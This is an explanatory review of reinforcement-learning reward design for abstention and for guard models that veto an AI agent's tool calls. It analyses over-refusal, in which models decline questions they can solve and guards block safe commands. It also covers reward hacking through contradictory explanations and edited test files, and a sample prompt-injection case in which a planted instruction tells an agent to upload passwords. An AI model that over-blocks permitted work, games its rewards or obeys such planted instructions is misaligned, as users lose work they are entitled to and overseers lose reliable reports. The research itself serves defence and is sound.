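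The scoring described earlier for factual questions gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, Chow's rule sets the threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 when λ is 4.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Answering an easy question earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.45 − 0.55 × 4 = −1.75. The best policy answers the easy questions, declines the hard ones and earns 0.375 per question.

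Suppose that each training update changes the model's tendency to answer by the same amount on every question. The easy questions push this tendency up in proportion to 0.75 and the hard ones push it down in proportion to 1.75, so the model becomes less likely to answer both. Declining everything gives an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for answering everything, so the average reward rises even as the model stops answering questions it can solve.

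*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this collapse in simplified models. The collapse occurs only if answering everything loses reward on average, questions share the parameters that control whether to answer, and declining is an action that training can reinforce. If each question had its own parameter for whether to answer, training would come close to Chow's rule.

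Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show why this can fail to prevent the collapse. The effects of the reward and the penalty on the decision to answer are both multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.01, so both effects fade as the model stops answering. Within ten training steps in their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

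### Why over-abstention can be temporary or permanent

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict where training will go by comparing two payments. Suppose that declining pays b for certain, while an attempt pays r with probability p and otherwise nothing. In a GRPO group that contains both, attempts gain on average if

p·r/b > 1

and refusals gain if the left-hand side is below 1. To apply this to the abstention rule, add λ to every reward. Declining then pays b = λ, a right answer pays r = 1 + λ and a wrong answer pays 0. The condition becomes p(1 + λ) > λ, or λ < p/(1 − p).

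This is Chow's threshold, except that p is the model's average accuracy when it answers, rather than its chance of answering a particular question correctly. The comparison therefore predicts the direction of training for the model as a whole, not the best decision on each question. It also assumes that training subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

#### A numerical case from school mathematics

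Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using grade-school maths problems. The model's average accuracy was 0.701, so the predicted limit on the penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this limit. The expected rewards below are 1·p − λ(1 − p), where p is the accuracy and λ is the penalty.

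| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed | Expected reward for answering at 70.1% accuracy | The same at 80% accuracy | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | +0.53 | +0.68 | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | +0.14 | +0.42 | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | −0.18 | +0.21 | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | −2.10 | −1.08 | At most 1% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, answering initially lost reward, so the simple condition predicts that the model would stop answering. But it kept answering long enough to improve. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more reward than declining.

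With a penalty of 9.38, the accuracy of the answers also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but it had to reach 90% for answering to earn more reward than refusing. Both models stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. They then declined every test problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts, although the best policy would almost certainly have answered most of those.

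Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving accuracy and disappearing attempts. If accuracy passes the required level while the model still answers often enough, over-abstention is temporary. If attempts disappear first, nearly every group contains only refusals, which all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. When the model answers 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an answer. Che and colleagues' analysis suggests that escape remains possible but can take an extremely long time, and one run with a 7-billion-parameter model did eventually recover.

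*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) had already reported both selective and total refusal on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still declining over 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle. Anyone who stopped the first run at step 80 would have wrongly concluded that a penalty of 10 was too high.

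#### Testing whether improvement rescues a run

A recovery could have other causes, so Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control on another kind of logic puzzle. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some rules. A "yes" without proof earned a guaranteed reward, while a "no" could earn more but needed a valid justification. Always answering "yes" was the equivalent of always declining in the maths test.

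Some runs rewarded a "no" only if a program confirmed the justification. Others rewarded it at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both rules gave the same average reward at the start, but only the first gave more as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the predicted limit, the model ended up giving mostly honest answers in five of the runs with real checking, while all nine random-reward runs collapsed. This supports the explanation that runs avoid collapse because the model improves. There was no such control for abstention, and the maths run with a penalty of 2.93 used a single random seed.

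### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel a large penalty but can also make a tiny one too strong. If four responses in a group of eight are wrong and the other four decline to answer, the normalised scores are −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the refusals, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10.

*EchoSpec* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in agents that search for evidence. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent that has found the evidence should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%. But with division by the standard deviation, agents were declining 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Subtracting only the average preserved the penalty's intended effect.

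Che and colleagues analyse what happens when a model has almost stopped answering. If a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven refusals, the answer's normalised score is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. With that penalty, λ, at 4.5, the designer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.82, but in this case training pushes the threshold towards 0.5.

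Dividing by the standard deviation may also explain a result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the reward for abstaining varied between training runs. When it was −1, the models answered nearly everything. When it was −0.9, the number of answers dropped sharply, even though the best policy would abstain only if the chance of being right was below 5%. Raising the reward further, up to 0, didn't gradually increase abstention.

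Removing the division doesn't help if the rewards are wrong. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), one model received a reward of 0.85 for saying "I don't know", with no division. When training used an answer key to grade answers, the trained model declined 38% of questions and got 16% wrong. When training used a lenient language model as the judge, the trained model declined 17% and got 33% wrong, because the judge kept rewarding wrong answers.

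### A closer match to a veto policy

Another experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov is closer to judging someone else's action. A model read a Python function and decided whether it had a bug. It received a reward of 0.3 for calling the function correct, whether or not it was. For reporting a bug, it received r if it gave an input on which the function failed, and 0 otherwise. Reporting a bug is like a veto, although it didn't stop the function from running.

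If q is the probability of a bug and p is the chance of finding a valid failing input when there is one, reporting a bug earns q·p·r on average. The model should report a bug when q is above the veto threshold of 0.3/(p·r). The thresholds below use p = 0.735, the value for a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder before this training. The results are from after 100 training steps.

| Reward for a confirmed bug | Implied threshold | Buggy functions reported | Correct functions passed |
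|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | Above 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 0.80 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 0.50 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 0.33 | 93% | 45% |

With the largest reward, the model wrongly reported a bug in 55% of correct functions, even though a false report earned nothing and passing the function would have earned 0.3. A smaller reward gave a better balance. Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, showed the same pattern, passing 78% of correct functions at a threshold of 0.50 and 52% at 0.33. Each setting had only one run.

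The spread from buggy functions to correct ones has the same cause as the collapse in the maths test. Bottman and Oblomkov found that an update on one kind of function changed the verdict on the other kind almost as much as on the same kind. Each reward for catching a bug therefore makes the model more likely to report bugs in all functions, and updates on correct functions have to offset this.

In a test with the reward at 0.51, a model trained without any correct functions reported every buggy function after 30 steps, but also every correct one, which makes it a blanket veto. When training included both correct and buggy functions, the same reward had the opposite effect at first, and the share of buggy functions reported fell from 66% to 0% before recovering to 39%. A designer who trains a veto policy mostly on harmful commands could expect a similar drift towards blocking everything,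 even if the reward table penalises wrong vetoes.

### Ways to avoid the collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for attempts and tightening it once the model has improved. In the maths test, accuracy reached about 79% with the lowest penalty, which raises the limit on the penalty from 2.34 at the start to 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8. They haven't tested the schedule on abstention. On their harder logic puzzles, models trained first with a more generous reward stayed at least 67% honest in three runs, while those that began with the stricter one fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

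Arora and colleagues change what training maximises. If c is the value of retreating, between 0 and 1, their objective is

(1 − c)·log(probability of success) + c·log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. In a group of eight attempts with one success, five retreats and two errors, and with c set to 0.4, the average reward under the ordinary rule is 0.375. Each retreat scores slightly above that, so retreats become more likely. Under the new objective, apart from a small smoothing term, the success gets a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/6 = 0.67 and each retreat gets 0.4/6 = 0.07. Retreats now fall below the average of 0.125 and become less likely, while the success is strongly reinforced. The method still needs occasional successes to learn from. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered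 the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

Che and colleagues remove declining from training. Their model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it earns reward both for being right and for reporting its confidence accurately. The designer then chooses a cut-off and withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. A designer could likewise train a veto policy only to estimate the probability of harm and set the cut-off by hand, as in the Atari blocker. Training would then include no veto action to reward too much, and the designer could change the cut-off without retraining, but the outcomes of blocked commands would still be missing.

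## Guard models that check an agent's tool calls

A guard model that judges another agent's tool calls before they run acts as a veto policy. The guard in *StepGuard*, a language model with 4 billion parameters, reads the user's request, the available tools, the session so far and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and the type of risk. An unsafe verdict blocks the call. The guard's reward table scores wrong blocks and missed harm almost equally, but the guard still blocked too many safe calls.

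### Safe and unsafe examples with a shared history

Unsafe actions are rare in real logs, so the researchers used a language model to write and simulate sessions in groups of four. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to summarise a file, and an attacker has planted an instruction in that file to upload the project's passwords. A group could contain:

- a session in which the agent uploads the passwords
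- the same session up to that point, after which the agent notices the risk and declines
- the same session up to that point, after which the agent ignores the planted instruction and writes the summary
- a separate session with the same tools and no attack, in which the agent uploads a report because the user asked for it

The first three sessions are identical until the risky step, so the guard can't get the label right from the history alone. The fourth discourages it from treating every upload as unsafe. Adding such ordinary sessions raised the guard's F1 score on one test from 69.2 to 75.2. (F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of blocks that were correct.)

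Benign uses of sensitive tools were still the largest group of the final guard's wrong blocks. In another 25.7% of wrong blocks, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely.

Language models also labelled and filtered these sessions, so errors the models share could have survived. In one batch, the filters kept only 1,630 of 5,250 groups. The final training set had 7,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe. The researchers used 3,000 for supervised training, in which the guard imitates written answers, and 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO.

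### A reward for the verdict and the type of risk

The reward for each answer is

r = 0.5 × [the verdict is right] + 0.5 × [the verdict and the risk type are both right]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. An answer therefore earns 0, 0.5 or 1. A wrong verdict earns nothing even if the risk type is right, so the guard can't collect reward for identifying an attack and then letting it through.

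The second half of the reward, for naming the risk type, can shift the veto threshold slightly. Suppose the guard names the right risk type in 60% of its correct unsafe verdicts and 90% of its correct safe ones. A correct block then earns 0.8 on average and a correct approval earns 0.95, while either mistake earns 0. The threshold is 0.95/1.75, or about 0.54, which slightly favours allowing the action. If risk types were easier to name for unsafe actions than for safe ones, the reward would slightly favour blocking.

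### Over-blocking that began before any reward

After supervised training, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. This bias appears to come from the supervised training itself. The guard hadn't yet received any reward, its training data contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and the model it started as had the opposite bias. In a separate comparison, that starting model passed 98.9% of safe examples but caught only 22.2% of unsafe ones. Training probably shifted the bias because signs of danger, such as a sensitive tool or a suspicious message, are easier to learn than the details that make an action acceptable.

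*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a guard that labels users' requests as harmful or harmless. After supervised training, the guard correctly labeled 97.8% of harmful requests and 69.0% of harmless ones. More supervised data made it better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones, so its average accuracy barely changed.

Reinforcement learning with the nearly even reward table reduced StepGuard's gap from 21.8 to 13.0 points. One reason it didn't close the gap may be that GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group get equal rewards, so a safe command that the guard blocks every time is the hardest to correct.

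*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in guards that judge medical prescriptions. When all the answers in a group agree and fall short of the maximum reward, the method replaces the worst one with a correct reference answer so that the guard has something to learn from. This happened in about 5% of groups.

### Re-weighting the class with more errors

The researchers behind *StepGuard* left the rewards alone and changed how strongly each example affects training. They multiply each answer's usual GRPO score, A, by two weights:

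A′ = c · w · A

The weight c corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch. It is the batch size divided by twice the number of examples with the same label, within set limits. The weight w depends on the accuracy gap:

Δ = (accuracy on safe examples − accuracy on unsafe examples) − g₀

- for a safe example, w = 1 + λ · max(−Δ, 0)
- for an unsafe example, w = 1 + λ · max(Δ, 0)

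Here g₀ is the target gap, and λ controls how strongly the weights respond. In the experiments, λ was 2, the method ignored gaps smaller than 0.02, and it kept the weights between 0.75 and 1.5.

#### One update with numbers

Suppose a batch contains 32 safe and 32 unsafe commands, so c is 1 for both. The guard is right on 70% of the safe ones and 85% of the unsafe ones, and the target gap is zero. Then Δ is −0.15, which gives safe commands a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.3 and unsafe ones a weight of 1.

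One of the safe commands is `rm -rf build`, and the folder holds only compiled files. The guard's eight answers have an average reward of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.41:

| Answers | Reward | GRPO score | After re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 say "safe" with the right risk type | 1 | +0.90 | +1.18 |
| 2 say "safe" with the wrong risk type | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| 2 say "unsafe" | 0 | −1.51 | −1.96 |

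The two answers in the middle row have the right verdict but become less likely, because most answers in their group did better. The six "safe" answers together still gain, and re-weighting increases that gain by 30%.

The weight applies after the division by the standard deviation, so the division can't cancel it the way it can cancel a larger penalty in the reward table. Counting each safe command 1.3 times pushes the veto threshold from 0.5 towards 1.3/2.3, or about 0.57. Elkan's method of changing the mix of training examples has the same effect, but this weight is recalculated for every batch and returns to 1 when the gap closes. Re-weighting also works in the other direction. It closed the gap faster than plain GRPO when the researchers started from a model that missed too much harm.

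Re-weighting can't help with a safe command that the guard blocks in all eight answers, because every score is then zero.

Aiming for equal accuracy on both classes is also a design choice. A designer who considers missed harm worse could set g₀ to −0.10 to target accuracy 10 points higher on unsafe actions than on safe ones.

### What re-weighting changed

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. One used 70% safe examples in training, and the other gave every safe example a fixed weight of 1.5 and every unsafe one 0.5. The tests used recorded sessions and proposed calls. The last two columns apply the measured error rates to a coding agent that proposes 1,000 commands, 50 of them harmful.

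| Training | Safe examples passed | Unsafe examples caught | Gap | Wrong blocks | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 21.8 | 292 | 4.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 13.0 | 235 | 5.9 |
| GRPO with re-weighting | 78.4% | 86.4% | 8.0 | 205 | 6.8 |
| GRPO with 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 8.3 | 147 | 11.9 |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 7.9 | 139 | 11.3 |

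The bottom two methods have gaps about as large as re-weighting's, but in the opposite direction. They overcorrected, and their guards missed more than a fifth of the unsafe examples.

Re-weighting makes about 29 fewer wrong blocks than plain GRPO but misses about one more harmful command. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed harmful command is than a wrong block. If it is 20 times as bad, re-weighting has the lowest weighted total of errors in the table. At 10 times, the fixed weights are better, and at 35 times, plain GRPO is better. These counts only illustrate the trade-off, because the test examples are probably harder to judge than most real commands.

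#### Results with a working agent

The researchers also used the guards to supervise an agent on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the agent handles tasks such as email, banking and travel booking while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. AgentDyn has longer tasks, including shopping and work on GitHub, and some of its third-party instructions are helpful. When the guard blocked a call, the agent received feedback and could revise its plan. Utility is the agent's score on the users' ordinary tasks.

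| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| StepGuard with plain GRPO | 0.9% | 85.3% | 9.0% | 60.0% |
| StepGuard with re-weighting | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% |

Re-weighting raised utility by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each. The guards trained with and without re-weighting learned from the same rewards, so the reward table alone would not have predicted that the agent would complete fewer tasks without re-weighting.

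The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The re-weighted guard's figures are averages of three evaluations of one trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. All the AgentDyn utility scores are multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 tasks, so 6.7 points would be about four tasks.

The re-weighted guard had more difficulty with a third benchmark, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out openly malicious requests. The guard reduced the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion of benign tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%, so re-weighting doesn't always eliminate over-blocking.

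A smaller test used 100 hand-labelled recorded sessions from another source, 50 safe and 50 unsafe. Re-weighting raised the guard's accuracy from 68% to 76% on safe sessions and from 82% to 88% on unsafe ones, which amounts to four more correct verdicts on safe sessions and three more on unsafe ones. In the larger tests, by contrast, the guard gained accuracy on safe examples but lost some on unsafe ones.

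### Changing the data instead of the weights

Huang and colleagues reduced over-blocking by choosing different training data. Their reward was always 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

| Training | Harmless requests judged correctly | Harmful requests judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with one new harmless dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
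| With seven new harmless datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.1% | 86.0% |

A dataset is "new" if it wasn't used in the supervised training. When the harmless examples in reinforcement learning resembled those the guard had already seen, its training reward was nearly perfect, but its accuracy on harmless test requests got worse. The guard was learning to recognise familiar harmless requests rather than what makes a request harmless.

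New data can also help a guard catch harm it would otherwise miss. Adding 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to StepGuard's reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by 8.3 points on a test drawn from AgentHarm. Re-weighting improved overall accuracy by only 0.7 points over plain GRPO. It can shift a guard's errors from one class to the other, but it can't supply examples of kinds of harm missing from the training data.

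### Asking for a diagnosis before the verdict

TS-Guard, the guard that Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained with GRPO, answers three questions about each proposed tool call:

- Is the user's request harmful?
- Is the call linked to an attack by a third party, such as a planted instruction?
- Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

The reward starts at 1 and falls by 1/3 for each wrong answer. A guard that detects a planted instruction but lets the call through therefore gets 2/3, while StepGuard would give it 0 for the same mistake. The penalty is also the same however wrong the verdict is. Labelling an unsafe action controversial reduces the reward as much as labelling it safe, although a person might still catch the first error.

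The two extra questions don't change the veto threshold, because the guard's reward for answering them doesn't depend on the verdict it then gives. They can reduce over-blocking only by improving the guard's estimate of the risk. Mou and colleagues argue that the extra answers improve detection by giving the guard more detailed feedback in training.

The results below treat controversial calls as unsafe. The shares of safe calls blocked follow from the published accuracy, recall and number of examples.

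| Test set | TS-Guard: unsafe calls caught | TS-Guard: safe calls blocked | GPT-4o: unsafe calls caught | GPT-4o: safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 97% | 46% | 96% | 78% |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | 94% | 4% | 60% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | 89% | 7% | 100% | 62% |

TS-Guard blocked far fewer safe calls than GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model not trained for this task. The comparison can't show how much the extra questions contributed, because TS-Guard had also trained on similar sessions. Some of its training data came from other parts of ASB, the test set on which it blocked the fewest safe calls. The fairest comparison would be with a copy of TS-Guard rewarded only for its verdict.

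Whether TS-Guard blocks too much or too little also depends on the test. It blocked almost half the safe calls in AgentHarm, but in *StepGuard*'s comparison it passed 94.4% of safe examples and caught only 74.7% of unsafe ones. When TS-Guard supervised the agent on AgentDojo, utility was 92.8% and attackers succeeded 6.2% of the time. Compared with StepGuard, utility was two points higher, but attackers succeeded about five times as often.

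#### Writing the evidence first

Khosravi and colleagues provide a cleaner test of guards that diagnose risks before giving a verdict. Their guards read a patient's profile and a proposed prescription, check 17 types of risk, and judge whether the prescription is safe. After ordinary supervised training, the guards often flagged a safe prescription just because the patient had a chronic illness or took several drugs.

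The researchers then trained each guard to write out the relevant facts about the drug and the patient, and to give its evidence for each risk before deciding whether to flag it. After this training, nine of the twelve models blocked a smaller share of safe prescriptions. Neither an extra round of the original training nor putting the finished check in the prompt had this effect. The guards apparently had to write the check themselves to improve, although the new answer format may also have helped.

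This method uses no reward. Before judging `rm -rf build`, a guard for a coding agent could similarly write down what the folder contains and whether the user asked to delete it.

### Penalising missed harm most

Khosravi and colleagues also trained the same supervised guards with GRPO and a much more detailed reward:

R = 0.5 × [the verdict is right] + γ·C + B − Ω

C rewards naming the right risks and is worth up to 2 points. The factor γ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0.25 if it is wrong. B contains small bonuses, including 0.2 for a complete list of risks. Ω contains the penalties:

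- 1.0 for calling an unsafe prescription safe
- 0.3 for each risk flagged wrongly
- 0.3 for a verdict that contradicts the flags
- up to 0.1 for a long answer

The researchers added the first two penalties after an initial run in which the guards caught fewer unsafe prescriptions and flagged too many risks.

Suppose a patient with poor kidney function receives a prescription for ibuprofen, and kidney damage is the only risk. Blocking it for the right reason earns 0.5 + 2 + 0.2 = 2.7, and allowing it with no risks flagged earns 0.125 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.675. For a safe prescription, allowing it earns 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.2, and blocking it because of one imagined risk earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. (These sums leave out a bonus for risks that the model finds difficult.)

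The difference h is therefore 3.375, s is 2.3, and the veto threshold is about 0.41. Without the penalty of 1.0 for missed harm, the threshold would be about 0.49. This penalty is the largest in the rule, but it makes the guard only slightly more cautious because the rewards for naming risks are larger.

Those rewards also make the threshold depend on the diagnosis. If the guard rates the ibuprofen as probably unsafe but names the wrong risk, blocking it earns only 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the threshold rises to 0.68. The rewards therefore encourage a guard that can't identify the danger to let through a larger number of dangerous prescriptions. This would be a poor rule for a coding agent, because a command that will probably destroy something is worth blocking even if the guard can't identify what it would destroy.

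#### The same reward with opposite effects

The self-written check and the reward training each started from the same supervised guard, and no guard received both. Each cell shows the share of unsafe prescriptions the guard caught, then the share of safe ones it blocked.

| Starting model | Supervised training | With the self-written check | With reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% / 24.6% | 97.1% / 17.1% | 95.5% / 12.9% |
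| Qwen3-14B | 96.6% / 13.4% | 96.0% / 7.2% | 97.6% / 12.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 3.7% | 95.8% / 14.6% | 98.8% / 12.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% / 15.4% | 96.6% / 16.9% | 98.4% / 40.1% |

Reward training nearly halved the share of safe prescriptions that Qwen3-4B blocked, but it more than doubled the share that ShieldGemma-2B blocked. Over-blocking fell in five of the twelve models and rose in the other seven. The reward weights were the same for every model, so they can't explain this difference.

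Llama-Guard-2 doesn't fit Khosravi and colleagues' claim that over-blocking rose in models that were already prone to it. Before any training on prescriptions, it blocked 80.3% of the safe ones, compared with 56.4% for ShieldGemma-2B. Yet reward training reduced Llama-Guard-2's over-blocking rate from 17.4% to 13.1%.

The choice of training cases may also have mattered. For reward training, the researchers kept prescriptions on which a supervised guard's answers disagreed with each other or were all wrong. If they did this separately for each model, Qwen3-4B would have trained mostly on safe prescriptions it tended to block, and WildGuard mostly on unsafe ones it tended to miss. That would explain the direction of change in both models, but not the rise in ShieldGemma-2B.

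Among the guards with reward training, two had the highest recall, 98.9%, but they blocked 24.3% and 27.7% of safe prescriptions. Their accuracy was 87.8% and 86.1%. Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy of any guard, 94.5%, with the self-written check and no reward training.

These guards made one decision about each written case, and language models generated most of the cases and labels. The results show how a reward can affect a guard's judgments, but not how an agent would respond to a block.

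### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

A guard's explanation can contradict its verdict. Huang and colleagues saw this when they rewarded their guard for using the same keywords as a reference answer. The guard could label a request harmful, argue in its explanation that it was harmless, and still earn a high reward.

A reward for word overlap with a reference answer can give a high score to an answer whose explanation contradicts its verdict. Suppose the reference answer is "Harmful: this request seeks to delete another user's files." The answer "Harmful: this request does not seek to delete another user's files" contains nearly all the same words, so it would score highly. In Yao and colleagues' study of image questions, the reward table with a similar term produced less reward hacking, so such a term isn't always harmful, but it can't detect whether two parts of an answer agree.

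A contradictory explanation was especially damaging in Huang and colleagues' system because their guard adds its explanation to the user's request rather than blocking anything, and the main model then decides how to respond. A veto policy would still block the right command in this case, but its explanation could mislead a person reviewing the block or an agent trying to correct its plan.

#### Replacing keywords with a judge

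Huang and colleagues replaced the keyword reward with a language model acting as judge. An answer earns 1 only if it passes three checks, and otherwise earns 0:

- The answer contains exactly one valid label.
- The label is correct.
- The explanation agrees with both the label and the reference explanation.

During the first six training steps, the keyword reward quickly approached its maximum, while the judge's reward was lower. Huang and colleagues take the rapid rise as a sign of reward hacking, which is plausible because they had found contradictory answers with high scores. But the judge's lower reward isn't evidence that the judge was accurate, because a judge that rejected many good answers would also produce a low reward.

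The final evaluation doesn't settle this, because it also used a language model to decide whether the label was right and the explanation consistent. If the judges in training and evaluation accept the same bad explanations, the guard can learn to write them and still score well. Two people checked 128 examples from the dataset and agreed with 128 and 127 of them. This supports the quality of the training data, but it is weak evidence that the judge is right about the guard's own answers.

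The judge also compares each explanation with a reference written by another language model, so it may reject a valid reason that the reference didn't mention. Even a consistent explanation may not give the real reason for the verdict. A guard could block `rm -rf build` because it has learned to block commands containing `rm`, then write a believable explanation about lost files.

A program can detect some contradictions without a judge. In MedGuardBench, a prescription is safe exactly when it has no flagged risks, so a simple rule can subtract 0.3 when the verdict doesn't match the flags. That rule can't check the written reasoning. StepGuard's reward doesn't cover the written analysis either, so a guard could earn full reward with the right verdict, the right risk type and an analysis that supports neither.

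## Penalising the acting agent for forbidden actions

A rule that detects harmful commands can also be used to train the agent that proposes them, so that it learns to restrain itself and the veto policy has less to stop. Results about self-restraint are only indirect evidence about vetoing another agent's actions. A penalty also gives weaker protection than a block. The penalised Atari agents, for example, kept causing catastrophes.

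### One reward for the result and another for each action

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains agents with two rewards. One is the usual reward for finishing the task. The other comes from a rule engine, a program that checks each action against hand-written rules. It penalises forbidden actions and credits actions that meet a requirement. For example, it might penalise a coding agent for overwriting a file it hasn't read, and credit it for reading the file first.

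The rules cover behaviour that doesn't decide whether the task succeeds. Li's company, Pine AI, runs agents that make phone calls for people. Such an agent might settle a billing dispute by calling someone who had asked not to be contacted, and a reward for settling the dispute wouldn't discourage the call.

Agents trained only on the outcome reward solved simulated administration and customer-service tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained on both rewards still solved the tasks, with no violations in almost every episode.

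### What four failed attempts can teach

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing from the outcome reward when every attempt fails. On one set of file-handling tasks, this happened in 65% of training steps. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the sum of an attempt's penalties and credits, and β the weight on that sum. The total reward is R = O + βΦ, and its variance within the group is:

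Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. The remaining term, β²·Var(Φ), is positive as long as the attempts differ in their penalties or credits.

Li and Shi give the example of four attempts to fix a bug, all of which fail a hidden test. Suppose a credit is worth 0.5, a penalty is worth −1 and β is 1:

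| What the attempt did | Outcome reward | Penalty or credit | Difference from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests | 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Made measurable progress | 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Edited the test file | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Ran a destructive command | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

With the outcome reward alone, all four differences would be zero. With the second reward, training makes the first two kinds of behaviour more likely and the last two less likely, even though nobody fixed the bug.

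The formula shows whether training has a signal to learn from, but not whether that signal encourages useful behaviour. Without the credits, the four attempts would score 0, 0, −1 and −1, and training would still favour the careful ones. But an attempt that ran no commands would also score 0, so training would favour it just as much.

Li and Shi tested the idea on real software bugs that were too hard for their 8-billion-parameter model. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of the increase was guaranteed, because the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. The penalised behaviours, such as repeating a command that had just failed, also became rarer, but neither version of the agent fixed the bugs.

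### The inaction trap

An agent that receives only penalties does best by doing nothing, which is the acting agent's equivalent of a blanket veto. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They demonstrated it by training a model with 30 billion parameters to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They compared five reward signals, with three runs of each:

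- A penalty for each step that produced an error, with no other reward, reduced success to essentially zero in all three runs.
- The same penalty with a credit for progress collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third.
- Three signals that contained credits but no penalties kept working in every run.

Errors are a normal part of looking for a proof, so this penalty discouraged something the agent needed to do. A penalty for deleting files might do less damage. None of the five signals combined the penalty and the outcome reward without also giving credit, so the sweep shows that a penalty fails on its own but not how much adding an outcome reward would help.

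An outcome reward may not be enough to keep an agent trying if it rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent finishes 10% of its tasks for a reward of 1, and commits four violations per attempt at a penalty of 0.25 each. If the rewards and penalties are added, an attempt is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent would average 0.1 per attempt if it learned to avoid the violations, but it may stop trying before then, like the models that stopped answering maths questions. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties for using tools early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

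#### Very large penalties and early stops

*ToolRLA* (2026) sets a penalty of 10 for breaking compliance rules, such as the ban on recommending individual stocks. An otherwise perfect run scores about −7 with a violation and about 3 without one, and any run without a violation scores at least 0. This makes compliance the top priority, but it also makes inaction attractive. If the chance of a violation in an otherwise perfect run is v, its expected score is about 3 − 10v. If an idle run scores 0, an agent that can't get v below about 30% would do better by staying idle.

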